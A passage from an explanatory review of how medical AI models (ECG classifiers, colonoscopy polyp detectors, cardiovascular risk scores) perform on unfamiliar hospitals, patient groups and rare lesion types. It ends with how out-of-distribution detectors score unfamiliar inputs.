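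The 2025 competition set a harder task, detecting Chagas disease from ECGs. This parasitic infection is common in parts of Latin America and can damage the heart years later. A blood test detects it, but many regions can test only a few people. Reyna, Koscova and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*, therefore asked for models that rank patients by risk. Each model's score was the share of all infected people who appeared in the top 5% of its ranking. A random ranking would score 0.05.

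| Hidden Brazilian data | Median team | Winning team |
|---|---|---|
| REDS-II, validation part | 0.279 | 0.445 |
| REDS-II, test part | 0.275 | 0.468 |
| SaMi-Trop 3 | 0.236 | 0.376 |
| ELSA-Brasil | 0.100 | 0.125 |

ELSA-Brasil contains 13,739 people, about 280 of them infected. If a clinic could test 687 of the participants, using the winning model to choose them would find about 35 infected people, compared with 28 for the median model and 14 for random selection.

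Reyna and colleagues see the falling scores as a sign of how difficult it is to generalise to unseen data. But the training set included none of the hidden collections, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain why ELSA-Brasil was so much harder than REDS-II. Teams could have up to ten entries scored on the validation part of REDS-II, which may have helped them tune their models to that collection.

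The collections also differ in how the organisers built them. Half the recordings in the REDS-II test part came from infected people. To bring that down to 2%, the organisers made slightly altered copies of the uninfected recordings, about 48 for each original. If a model wrongly gave one uninfected recording a high score, its copies would probably score high too, and about 14 such recordings and their copies could fill the whole top 5%. ELSA-Brasil needed no copies because about 2% of its participants were infected, so results on it are probably the best guide to screening.

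The training labels were also poor. Most were patients' own reports of whether they had the disease. The confirmed cases came from a single Brazilian collection in which everyone was infected, and the organisers assumed that nearly 19,000 German patients were uninfected. A model could score well on such data partly by recognising which collection an ECG came from, the kind of shortcut that Geirhos and colleagues described. Stenhede and Ranjbar (2026), in *Biomarker-Based Pretraining for Chagas Disease Screening in Electrocardiograms*, tried to rely less on these labels by first training their network to predict blood test results from American ECGs. They came fifth, with an average score of 0.269 against the winner's 0.323.

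### Leaving out one collection at a time

*HeartBeatAI* (2026) tested a model for seven common ECG findings on four collections of ECGs: two Chinese (Chapman and CPSC2018), one American (Georgia) and one German (PTB-XL). The team first trained and tested the model on the same collection, then trained it on three and tested it on the fourth. They compared it with their own version of BioDG, an earlier method by Ballas and Diou that combines features from several layers of a network. The table gives macro-F1, the F1 score averaged equally over the seven findings.

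| Test collection | HeartBeatAI, trained on the same collection | HeartBeatAI, trained on the other three | BioDG version, trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| CPSC2018 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Georgia | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| PTB-XL | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The first column shows what local training achieves, so differences in difficulty between collections don't fully explain the losses in the second. Training on more data from elsewhere can also work better than training on local data. A plain network scored 0.28 on Georgia after training on 4,673 Georgia recordings, but 0.38 after training on 35,879 from the other collections.

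The new model averaged 0.56 over the four unseen collections, against 0.40 for the BioDG version. Almost all of that lead comes from Chapman, without which the averages are 0.46 and 0.45. Chapman contains only two of the seven findings, normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation, and the scores on it do not seem comparable. The plain network scored 0.73 for atrial fibrillation there but only 0.16 overall, which is too low for an average over two findings. The new model's score of 0.87 is too high for an average over seven findings if the five missing ones count as zero.

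The paper also cites BioDG's published results as a warning, saying macro-F1 fell from 40.44% on familiar sources to 22.42% on unseen ones. These figures come from two different versions of BioDG. Both versions dropped a lot, one from 38.50% to 22.42% and the other from 40.44% to 22.77%. The test on unseen sources also covered 15 diagnoses instead of 18.

The model's detection of atrial fibrillation transferred best, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.93 on the two Chinese collections and Georgia. As in the noise tests, extra beats that start in the ventricles were harder to detect, with an F1 score of about 0.03 on Georgia, although that collection had only 17 examples of them. The model also confused a mild conduction delay with a normal ECG on PTB-XL, and the team suspects that the collections define such delays differently. That would be a concept shift, which better signal handling would not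 fix.

### Pretraining on millions of ECGs

Labels are scarce, so many developers now start with a foundation model, a network trained on a very large unlabelled collection that others can adapt to particular tasks. In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* (2025), Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues examined how the choice of training ECGs affects these models. The team, led from Imperial College London, used 5.2 million recordings from Boston, Nashville, Brazil and Shanghai.

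The researchers trained their network on batches of ECGs to produce similar descriptions of two recordings from the same patient and different descriptions of recordings from different patients. They then trained a small second network to predict age or sex from those descriptions. These are not diagnoses, but every collection includes them.

When the second network was trained and tested on the same collection, pretraining on all four sources worked best, with an average AUROC of 0.955 for predicting sex. Pretraining on hospital patients alone worked better than on healthier groups, perhaps because sick hearts produce more varied ECGs. The team also trained the second network on Boston data and tested it elsewhere, with surprising results.

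| Test | Batches mixing all sources | Each batch from one source |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, AUROC for sex | 0.598 | 0.927 |
| Brazil, average error in age | 24.0 years | 7.9 years |
| Shanghai, AUROC for sex | 0.652 | 0.935 |
| Shanghai, average error in age | 14.5 years | 7.2 years |

The system did little better than chance at predicting patients' sex in Brazil, even though the first network had already processed more than a million ECGs from there. The descriptions formed a separate cluster for each source, which the researchers traced mainly to recording equipment. If a batch mixes sources, the easiest way to tell two patients apart is often by the machine that recorded them. The clusters disappeared when all the ECGs in a batch came from one source, which made that shortcut much less useful.

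The two training methods used data from the same patients and gave opposite results, so a supplier's statement that its model was trained on data from several continents is weak evidence of robustness.

### Adapting a model with a few local labels

A hospital could also retrain part of a model on its own ECGs. Vavaroutas and colleagues designed ADAPTOOD to decide how much to retrain. It combines two measures of how far the new ECGs lie from the old ones into a distance D, usually between 0 and 1. For a network with L layers, the number it retrains is the average of

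L × (1 − D) and L × e^(−αD),

where α controls how fast the second term shrinks. With ten layers and α = 1, it retrains about eight layers when D is 0.2 and five when D is 0.6. The direction is odd. The paper warns that a severe shift can leave a model with too little adaptation, yet its formula retrains fewer layers as the shift grows.

The team started with a model for atrial fibrillation and adapted it to five new datasets, using 100 labelled training samples for some tasks and 1,000 for others. ADAPTOOD also searches automatically for good training settings. The table shows accuracy with and without that search.

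| New task | Best rival method | ADAPTOOD without the search | ADAPTOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH, healthy or not | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.953 |
| PTB-DB, healthy or not | 0.875 | 0.882 | 0.922 |
| MIMIC ECGs, adult or newborn | 0.882 | 0.913 | 0.942 |
| MIMIC finger pulse waves, adult or newborn | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.975 |
| CODE-test, healthy or not | 0.894 | 0.906 | 0.922 |

ADAPTOOD performed best in every comparison, but much of its lead came from the search, which the other methods apparently did not have. Its headline gain of 12.9 percentage points in precision (another name for PPV) was over a weaker method, and its gain over the best competing method on that dataset was 5 points. Two of the tasks may also be fairly easy, since a newborn's heart beats about twice as fast as an adult's.

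### Predicting atrial fibrillation a year ahead

Some AI-ECG models estimate whether a patient with a normal rhythm will develop atrial fibrillation. Pfeifer, Lee and colleagues tested one at three American sites on 4,017 people aged 65 or over with no history of the condition (*Multi-Center Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECG Model*, 2026). Within a year, 240 (6.0%) were diagnosed with it.

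Of the 391 people the model flagged, 74 (19%) developed atrial fibrillation, compared with 4.6% of those it did not flag, so it separated higher from lower risk. However, it missed 166 of the 240 cases, a sensitivity of 31%. The paper reports this as a success because it exceeded the 20% minimum set in advance. It concludes that the results support clinical use of the model, which is a commercial product of Tempus, a company to which several authors have ties. The results support using the model to choose people for extra monitoring, but not to reassure those it does not flag.

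Predicting atrial fibrillation from ECGs seems to get harder outside hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction and Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Sinus-Rhythm Electrocardiograms*, a 2026 review, cites a test of a Mayo model in a general population. The model's c-statistic, a version of AUROC for events that happen over time, was about 0.69. According to the review, few developers have tested their models on several ethnic groups.

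### Risk scores from health records

Two risk models that perform equally well overall can also disagree about the same person. In 2020 the *BMJ* published a comparison of 19 models for long-term cardiovascular risk. All of them predicted disease reasonably well across a population, according to HealthExec's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction*. But for patients whose risk was about 10% on a conventional calculator, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) gave risks between 2.9% and 9.2%, and a neural network gave risks between 2.4% and 7.2%.

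Doctors use such scores to decide who should take statins. QRISK, the calculator that British GPs use, put 223,815 patients in the study above a risk of 7.5%. The University of Manchester's *revolutionary algorithms underestimate risk to patients* reports that machine learning would have put 57.8% of them below that threshold. Switching to another type of model could therefore change many patients' treatment, a danger that the BMJ's *Further scrutiny needed before they are used to make clinical decisions* (2020) also points out.

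Part of the disagreement comes from how the models handle censoring, which occurs when a patient's records end before the study period does. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years, and 400 of them move to another practice after five. The first practice records about 60 of these events among those who stay and 20 among those who leave. A model that counts the leavers as healthy after they move estimates the risk at 80 in 1,000, or 8%. QRISK allows for people who leave, but many of the machine learning models did not.

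Censoring cannot be the whole explanation, because versions of QRISK, a tool doctors use every day, also give the same patients different risks. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (2019) refitted QRISK on the records of 3.8 million English patients with different, equally defensible choices, such as whether to adjust for region or calendar year. Among women whose risk was 9–10% in the basic version, the fullest version gave 95% of them a risk between 4.4% and 16.3%. This is a case of underspecification, because the c-statistic was 0.86 or 0.87 for every version and so was almost no help in choosing between them.

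Calendar year made the biggest difference. For patients with the same risk factors, the rate of heart attacks and strokes fell by about 4% a year, or about a third over ten years (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). A score that ignores this trend soon overstates risk.

In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022) tested how well cardiovascular risk models perform in new regions and later years. They compared QRISK3 and other established scores, refitted to their data, with BEHRT, a neural network that processes a patient's diagnoses, drugs and tests in chronological order. The table gives AUROCs for five-year risk, first on a random split of English patients and then on three northern regions left out of training.

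| Outcome | BEHRT, random split | BEHRT, new regions | QRISK3, random split | QRISK3, new regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.895 | 0.883 |
| Stroke | 0.957 | 0.932 | 0.874 | 0.865 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.951 | 0.929 | 0.838 | 0.830 |

BEHRT's performance fell more in every row, but it still performed better, so here too the worse model had the smaller drop. The new regions were still in England, though, with the same health service and similar records.

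The study also excluded everyone whose records ended within five years and didn't show the disease being studied. For heart failure, this removed about two million of three million people. The comparison between models may still be fair, but the predicted probabilities would be too high for an ordinary practice, because the study kept people who fell ill early but excluded many healthy people who moved away.

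Records can also change abruptly, as they did when American hospitals switched to a new system of diagnosis codes on 1 October 2015. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* treats that date as a break and uses records from the following three months to set the weight of each older record in training.

Slower changes are harder to correct. When Li and colleagues trained models on patients from 2000 or earlier and tested them on each later year up to 2010, AUROC fell as the gap widened. Calibration also worsened, most of all for heart failure, whose incidence had changed the most. Retraining every year kept AUROC within 2% but barely improved calibration. One reason is that a five-year outcome takes five years to observe, so a model used in 2006 could learn only from patients whose follow-up began by about 2000. The delay is twice as long for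 a ten-year score.

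## Patients and lesions missing from the training data

A polyp detector can score well overall at a new hospital and still miss most polyps of a rare kind, because the score depends mainly on the common kinds.

### How an average hides a rare group

Suppose 2% of polyps are of a type that a detector finds half the time, and it finds 95% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is

0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 95% = 94.1%.

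That is 0.9 percentage points lower than if the rare type were no harder to find. In a test on 300 polyps, chance alone can move the result by about 2.5 points either way, so nobody would notice the difference.

Counting the rare type separately would help if the polyps were labelled by type. A test on 300 polyps would include about six of the rare type, and the detector would find about three. That should raise suspicion, because a detector with 95% sensitivity would miss two or more out of six only about 3% of the time. But three out of six is compatible with a true sensitivity from 12% to 88%. Measuring the sensitivity to within 10 points would take about 96 polyps of the rare type, or 4,800 polyps in all. Smaller gaps are hard even to notice. If the detector found 85% of the rare type, a study would need about 60 of them, or 3,000 polyps in all, to have an 80% chance of showing that the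 sensitivity was below 95%.

Few studies are that large. *COMPUTER-ASSISTED VERSUS UNASSISTED OPTICAL DIAGNOSIS OF COLORECTAL POLYPS* included 1,827 polyps of up to 5 mm, collected over four and a half years, and only 57 were sessile serrated lesions (SSLs). CADx gave a diagnosis for 860 of the polyps, which would include about 27 SSLs if SSLs were as common among them as in the full set.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) named this problem hidden stratification and found performance gaps of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of images. Models tended to do badly on subsets that were rare, poorly labelled or easy to confuse with another class. SSLs are often mislabelled and easy to confuse with hyperplastic polyps. Two of the researchers, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, describe a chest X-ray model in *Improving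 Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification* that was worse at detecting collapsed lungs in patients who still needed treatment. Its AUROC was over 15% lower for patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon also point out that an average doesn't reflect how harmful each error is. If 5% of cancers are a fast-growing type and software misses every one of those but no others, its sensitivity is 95%. A doctor who misses only slow-growing cancers could have the same sensitivity. They suggest that specialists list the subtypes that are dangerous and likely to cause errors, and that developers collect extra examples of those. In the polyp example, a study could then gather 96 polyps of the rare type instead of waiting to find them among 4,800 polyps.

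This only works for subtypes that someone has thought of. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) reports that algorithms that look for unlabelled subgroups can reveal systematic gaps in medical image models. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses the same problem for datasets that lack the patient details needed to define groups.

### Inflammatory bowel disease

Ulcerative colitis and Crohn's disease, together called inflammatory bowel disease (IBD), inflame the bowel for years and raise the risk of cancer, so patients have regular colonoscopies. Doctors look for dysplasia, abnormal tissue that can become cancer. Dysplasia is often flat with a blurred edge. *Complementary Roles of Artificial Intelligence and Disease-Specific Optical Diagnosis* explains that inflammation and healing can hide it or look like it. Many patients also have pseudopolyps, harmless lumps left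 by inflammation.

Developers have mostly left people with inflammatory bowel disease (IBD) out of their training data. Guerrero Vinsard, Fetzer and colleagues (2023) measured the effect at the Mayo Clinic in *Development of an artificial intelligence tool for detecting colorectal lesions*. They trained a detector on 2,550 images of polyps from people without IBD, then tested it on 2,016 lesions from people with IBD. They then retrained it on IBD images and tested it on a smaller set they had held back.

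| Type of lesion | Found by the original detector | Found after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Dysplastic lesions, including adenomas and cancers | 208 of 254 (82%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| SSLs | 101 of 128 (79%) | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| Hyperplastic and similar harmless polyps | 150 of 197 (76%) | 19 of 21 (90%) |
| Serrated epithelial change, a flat change of uncertain importance | 35 of 57 (61%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
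| Pseudopolyps | 468 of 1,380 (34%) | 107 of 108 images (99%) |

The paper reports that sensitivity rose from 50% to 95%, but these figures greatly exaggerate both the original problem and the improvement. Pseudopolyps made up two-thirds of the lesions in the first test, and according to the paper, endoscopists spot them easily. The original detector found 78% of the other lesions, a fairly good result on the ones that matter.

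The team also changed how it counted pseudopolyps. In the first test, each pseudopolyp counted separately. After retraining, the detector succeeded on an image if it boxed any pseudopolyp there, and some images contained more than 30. Without pseudopolyps, sensitivity rose from 78% to 89%, still a worthwhile gain. For dysplastic lesions alone, the rise from 82% to 90% could be due to chance.

The retrained detector still had difficulty with flat lesions. In white light, it found 32 of 35 slightly raised lesions but 9 of 12 completely flat ones. On images taken with dye, which many doctors use to look for dysplasia, a separately trained version found 9 of 22 flat lesions and 4 of 11 SSLs. Dye had made little difference to Shor and colleagues' detector in Japan, perhaps because full videos also showed the polyps in ordinary light. The effect of inflammation is unclear because two of the Mayo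 team's tables are inconsistent. In bowel without active inflammation, the detector missed 5 of 19 lesions according to one table and 3 of 41 according to the other.

*Artificial intelligence improves neoplasia detection in inflammatory bowel disease patients* describes another detector, built from 310,435 frames of bowels with IBD. *A MULTI-CENTRE, INTERNATIONAL VALIDATION STUDY EVALUATING A NOVEL COMPUTER AIDED DETECTION SYSTEM* (2025) then tested it on short clips, 131 with a lesion and 154 without. Ten experts and 11 general endoscopists watched the clips without the software and then with it. The table shows sensitivity.

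| Lesions | Software alone | General endoscopists | General endoscopists with software | Experts | Experts with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 131 | 94.7% | 73.7% | 89.2% | 90.5% | 93.4% |
| 29 that stood out from the lining | 100% | 93.7% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| 102 flat or nearly flat | 93.1% | 68.0% | 86.7% | 87.9% | 91.7% |

The software alone found more lesions than either group of doctors, and the study concludes that it was better than both. But the software also raised a false alarm on 29% of the clips without a lesion, compared with 20% for the experts and 18% for the general endoscopists. The study did not compare the software with an ordinary CADe product, so it does not show how much the special training data helped.

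Evidence from ordinary practice is weaker. MDedge's *AI-assisted colonoscopy in IBD* reports that an Israeli hospital compared 237 colonoscopies in IBD patients before it introduced GI Genius with 759 afterwards. The ADR was 6.3% before and 4% after, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.15). Examinations also became four minutes shorter, and the lead investigator suspects that doctors relied too much on the software. The two groups were not matched, and with so few adenomas the study could easily have missed a benefit. Detecting a rise in ADR from 6% to 8% would take about 2,500 colonoscopies in each group.

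*A pilot evaluation of the artificial intelligence system CAD-EYE* (Picardo, Menon and colleagues, 2025) tested Fujifilm's commercial CADx software on 97 lesions from 38 patients with IBD in Perth, Australia. The software classified 92 lesions correctly, including 52 of 54 pseudopolyps that doctors had left in place. However, labelling every lesion harmless would have been correct for 82 of the 97. The software recognised 12 of the 15 precancerous lesions, but with so few, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. The study also excluded patients with active inflammation and included only three flat lesions, so it mostly tested easier cases.

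A trial in Barcelona, which finished in March 2026, made a more direct comparison. Two doctors examined each IBD patient in turn, one using Olympus's ENDO-AID and the other using narrow-band imaging, according to Tundra Space's *Narrow Band Imaging Versus Artificial Intelligence for Colonic Surveillance*. This design can identify lesions that each method misses. But this trial too required patients to have no visible bowel inflammation, and its planned enrolment was only 60. Its registry entry gave no results as of July 2026.

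### Lynch syndrome

Lynch syndrome is an inherited fault in DNA repair that greatly increases the risk of bowel cancer. Unlike IBD, it leaves the bowel lining looking normal, and many of the polyps are adenomas that look much like anyone else's. A detector might therefore detect them well even if its training data included no one with the syndrome. But these adenomas can turn into cancer unusually fast, so missing one is more dangerous.

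Trials of ordinary screening often exclude these patients, so the results do not establish how well the AI works for them. For example, MDedge reports that an American trial of EndoVigilant, a CADe product, excluded people with IBD and people with known or suspected hereditary bowel cancer syndromes.

*Evaluation of artificial intelligence‐assisted colonoscopy for adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome*, by Ortiz, Rivero Sánchez and colleagues, describes TIMELY, a randomised trial designed for patients with Lynch syndrome and involving hospitals in Spain, Belgium, Germany and Italy. Such a trial measures how much the software adds to the doctor's own performance. Specialists who examine these patients tend to be careful, so the software could recognise nearly all the adenomas and still find few that the doctor would have missed.

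### Serrated and flat lesions

SSLs make up 5–10% of the lesions found at screening, according to *Computer aided detection for laterally spreading tumors and sessile serrated adenomas*, but they are much less common than adenomas in most training data. Trials have had mixed results on whether CADe helps doctors find them.

The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials that found no significant improvement in the detection of sessile serrated lesions (SSLs). *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials and looked at products separately. Doctors using ENDO-AID found SSLs in 36% more patients than doctors without software, and those using GI Genius found them in 25% more. Both estimates are very uncertain, especially the one for ENDO-AID, where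 the true increase could be anywhere from 3% to 79%. Pooling products that help with products that don't could explain part of the disagreement between the two analyses.

SSL detection can also improve when adenoma detection does not. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, the ADR was about 38% with or without CADe, but doctors found 0.30 SSLs per colonoscopy with it and 0.19 without (roughly 75 SSLs against 47). The difference in SSLs was a secondary result and only just significant (p = 0.049), so it needs repeating.

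The evidence is more consistent for flat adenomas. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* says CADe helps doctors find them. In COLO-DETECT, a British trial of GI Genius with 2,032 participants, doctors using the software found more slightly raised flat polyps (34% against 27%; Healio, 2023). However, these trials' results leave out any flat lesion that both the doctor and the software missed.

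CADx has a more serious problem with SSLs. *Artificial intelligence in the surgical management for colorectal cancer* reviews a study in which the POLAR system had a sensitivity of 89% overall but only 17.1% for SSLs. In another study, CAD EYE misclassified 22 of 23 SSLs, although its accuracy over all polyps was 81%. CAD EYE classifies polyps only as neoplastic (precancerous or cancerous) or hyperplastic, and SSLs are neoplastic but look more like hyperplastic polyps.

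This may partly explain why CADx does worse in the right side of the colon, where SSLs are more common. Suppose a system is right about 85% of adenomas and hyperplastic polyps but only 5% of SSLs. If SSLs are 1% of polyps on the left and 15% on the right, its accuracy is

left: 0.99 × 85% + 0.01 × 5% = 84.2%

right: 0.85 × 85% + 0.15 × 5% = 73.0%.

The system treats each type of polyp identically on both sides, yet its accuracy differs by 11 points.

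Specialists quoted in MDedge's *When It Comes to Polyp Diagnosis With CADx, Location Matters* offer other possible explanations. David Graham of University College London Hospital asked whether the software detects differences between adenomas on the two sides that doctors do not see. Raf Bisschops of KU Leuven noted that hyperplastic polyps also differ between the two sides, and that some weak systems may have lowered the results. Reporting accuracy for each polyp type on each side would help separate these explanations. If the gap remained for adenomas alone, SSLs could not be the cause.

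### Athletes, children and people with altered hearts

Years of hard training change the heart, so athletes often have a slow resting pulse and may have tall ECG waves that would suggest disease in someone else. A model trained on hospital patients might therefore raise many false alarms in athletes.

*Challenges in the application of ECG foundation models to out-of-domain populations* (Goelz, Lang and colleagues, 2026) compared the findings of ECG-FM, a model pretrained on 873,632 ECGs, with a cardiologist's for 43 professional athletes. Averaged across findings, the model's specificity was 97%, but its sensitivity was 33%. It identified slow heart rhythms reliably but had trouble with bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, and with sinus rhythm, the normal rhythm.

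A model that reported nothing at all could also be highly accurate, so the 89% accuracy the researchers cite is weak support for their conclusion that the model performed well. The low sensitivity is uncertain too. Among 43 people, some findings may have occurred only once or twice, so a single missed case could reduce the sensitivity for that finding to zero. The trouble with sinus rhythm may partly reflect differences in labelling, since a slow but normal rhythm can count as "sinus rhythm" in one dataset and "sinus bradycardia" in another.

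Children's ECGs also differ from adults', partly because children's hearts beat faster and the right ventricle is relatively larger early in life. In *ECG-based artificial intelligence for classifying left ventricular dysfunction and heart failure* (2026), Karabayir, Gilbert and Valika tested their model on 8,418 ECGs from children in Tennessee, 142 of them from patients with one of three conditions. One was heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, in which the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood but does not work properly, often because it is stiff. The table shows the model's AUROCs.

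| Patients | Ejection fraction below 40% | Ejection fraction of 40–49% | Heart failure with preserved ejection fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults from the main training source | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Adults in Tennessee | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Children in Tennessee | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The model separated children with a clearly weak heart from those without one at least as well as it did for adults, but it did worse in children on the other two conditions. Heart failure with preserved ejection fraction mostly affects older people, and in children it presumably has different causes and may affect the ECG differently. Because the 142 cases were divided among three conditions, each AUROC for children is quite uncertain. An AUROC of 0.97 also doesn't show that the threshold used for adults would suit children.

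Pacemakers are a clearer gap, because Carter and colleagues' study excluded ECGs recorded while a pacemaker was driving the heartbeat. Paced beats often have a wide QRS complex, as do beats in left bundle branch block, and the Brigham model did poorly on ECGs showing that condition. A model trained without paced ECGs would probably do at least as badly on them.

For some congenital heart defects, researchers have trained a model on affected patients. Tetralogy of Fallot is a combination of defects that surgeons repair in childhood. Patients then need regular scans for life, because the heart can gradually enlarge or weaken. Their ECGs are often abnormal even when they are well, so a model that only separated normal from abnormal ECGs would be of little use.

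A team led from Mount Sinai in New York instead trained a model on ECGs and MRI scans from people with a repaired heart, to estimate who most needs another scan. Although the training data came from the kind of patient the model was meant for, its performance still varied between the five other North American hospitals where the team tested it, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *Study Shows AI-Powered ECG Could Help Patients Requiring Lifelong Heart Monitoring* (2026).

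### Whether doctors can catch the errors

Published case reports tend to describe successes. Cannarozzi, Massimino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Colitis-Associated Cancer in Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, summarise two early case reports of AI in colitis, and in both the software correctly identified dysplasia.

Guerrero Vinsard and colleagues documented a failure in one of their ten test videos, which showed a slightly raised adenoma 2 mm across, with intermittent glare on the lens. The retrained detector boxed the adenoma in only 42% of frames, and it also drew boxes around biopsy forceps and normal lining. Under the usual rule of counting each polyp once, this would still be a success. The software displayed its confidence above a box only when that confidence exceeded 25%, so the doctor would have seen no confidence score for the adenoma in the frames where the detector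 missed it.

Doctors can easily dismiss a box around forceps, because they would not mistake forceps for a polyp. The clips from the IBD study suggest that doctors reject many false alarms. The software gave a false alarm on 29% of the clips without a lesion, but the general endoscopists' false alarm rate rose by only about one percentage point when they used it. They also rejected some correct boxes, since their sensitivity was 89.2% and would have been at least 94.7% if they had accepted every box.

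Lesions that the software misses are harder for doctors to catch, because both have trouble with some of the same ones. SSLs, for example, are hard for both to detect. The overlap is only partial, since the IBD software found many flat lesions that general endoscopists had missed. But when CADx misclassifies an SSL as hyperplastic, the result looks reasonable to a doctor who might have made the same mistake.

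## Systems that flag unfamiliar inputs

A doctor is more likely to question a wrong label for a sessile serrated lesion (SSL) if the software warns that the polyp looks unlike the training images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors produce such warnings by scoring how unfamiliar each input is. Fang and colleagues' proofs suggest that no single method will work for every kind of unfamiliar input, so a hospital needs to know how well a detector works on the kinds the hospital is likely to see.

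### How detectors calculate a score

Most detectors use numbers that the diagnostic network already produces. For each image or ECG, the network first calculates a long list of features, numbers that summarise the input. Its last layer then combines the features into one score per diagnosis, z₁ to z_K, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

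The simplest detector flags an input as unfamiliar when the highest of these probabilities is low. If a network gives three diagnoses scores of 4, 1 and 0, the highest probability is 54.6/58.3, or 94%, so the detector would not flag the input.

Scores of 1, −2 and −3 would also give 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

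E = −T × log(e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T)),

where T is a constant chosen by the developer. With T = 1, the energy is −4.07 for the first set of scores and −1.07 for the second. Higher energy means less familiar, so this detector is more suspicious of the second input, for which the evidence is weak for every diagnosis. Both methods still depend on the network's own scores, which can be high on unfamiliar inputs, as Hein and colleagues' theorem shows.

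Mahalanobis distance ignores the final scores and uses the features. The developer calculates the average features μ_c of the training images for each diagnosis c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around those averages. A new input with features f has the distance

D = the smallest value, over all diagnoses c, of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

A deviation adds more to the distance if the feature normally varies little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3. An input that differs from the nearest average by 3 on the first feature alone has a distance of 9/1 = 9. If it differs by 3 on the second feature alone, the distance is 9/9 = 1.

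The residual method uses only the directions in which the training features hardly vary. Suppose features A and B are almost equal in every training image, with values such as (2, 2) or (5, 5). The difference between A and B is then one of these directions. An image with the values (5, 1) breaks the pattern and has a residual r of |5 − 1|/√2, or about 2.8. An image with the values (20, 20) has a residual of zero, even if no training image had values nearly that high.

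ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the residual with the energy score. It treats the residual as the score of an extra, imaginary diagnosis. With T = 1, it ranks inputs by

V = α × r + E,

where α puts the residual on the same scale as the other scores. If α is 1 and r is 2.8, V is −1.2 for the first set of scores above and 1.8 for the second. A network that strongly favours one diagnosis can therefore cancel out an odd combination of features.

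Another approach is to compare several models. A deep ensemble consists of networks trained separately from different random starts. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times and switches off random parts of it each time. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, measure disagreement as

h(average p) − average of h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

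The function h is largest when p is 0.5. If two models both give a probability of 50%, both are unsure, but their disagreement is zero. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, their disagreement is 0.69 − 0.33, or about 0.37.

### Turning a score into a warning

The system issues a warning when the score passes a threshold. Developers can set the threshold without any unfamiliar examples, for instance so that 5% of familiar images exceed it. On colonoscopy video at 50 frames a second, that threshold would produce 2.5 false warnings a second, so the system would need to combine scores over time before showing a warning.

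A system can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Whether it should do so depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be compared with declining. If a wrong answer about a polyp is 20 times as bad as sending the polyp to the laboratory, the system should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1 in 20. Energy and distance scores don't directly measure that chance, so the developer needs unfamiliar examples with known diagnoses to find the score that corresponds to a 1 in 20 error rate.

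### Tests on tumours, surgery and brain scans

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on 14 datasets. They started with three networks. One picked out dividing cells in microscope images of tumours, one recognised instruments in gallbladder surgery, and one separated brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of people with normal cognition.

The table gives averages for near-OOD inputs, such as another type of tumour or operation. The last column is for a hypothetical hospital that has 10,000 images, 100 of them unfamiliar, and sets the threshold to catch 95 of those 100.

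| Detector | AUROC | Familiar images flagged | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns (Mahalanobis distance at many layers) | 0.961 | 12.0% | 1,185 |
| ViM | 0.807 | 48.8% | 4,830 |
| Residual | 0.798 | 49.9% | 4,944 |
| Mahalanobis distance at one layer | 0.786 | 51.3% | 5,078 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.532 | 91.7% | 9,079 |
| Energy | 0.488 | 92.3% | 9,141 |
| Random scores | 0.500 | 95.0% | 9,405 |

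AUROC here measures how well a detector ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones. The third column is almost certainly the share of familiar images flagged as unfamiliar, because its values for the tumour images are multiples of 1/251 and that test had 251 familiar images. The paper defines this measure inconsistently, and its definition could also be read as the share of unfamiliar images the detector misses.

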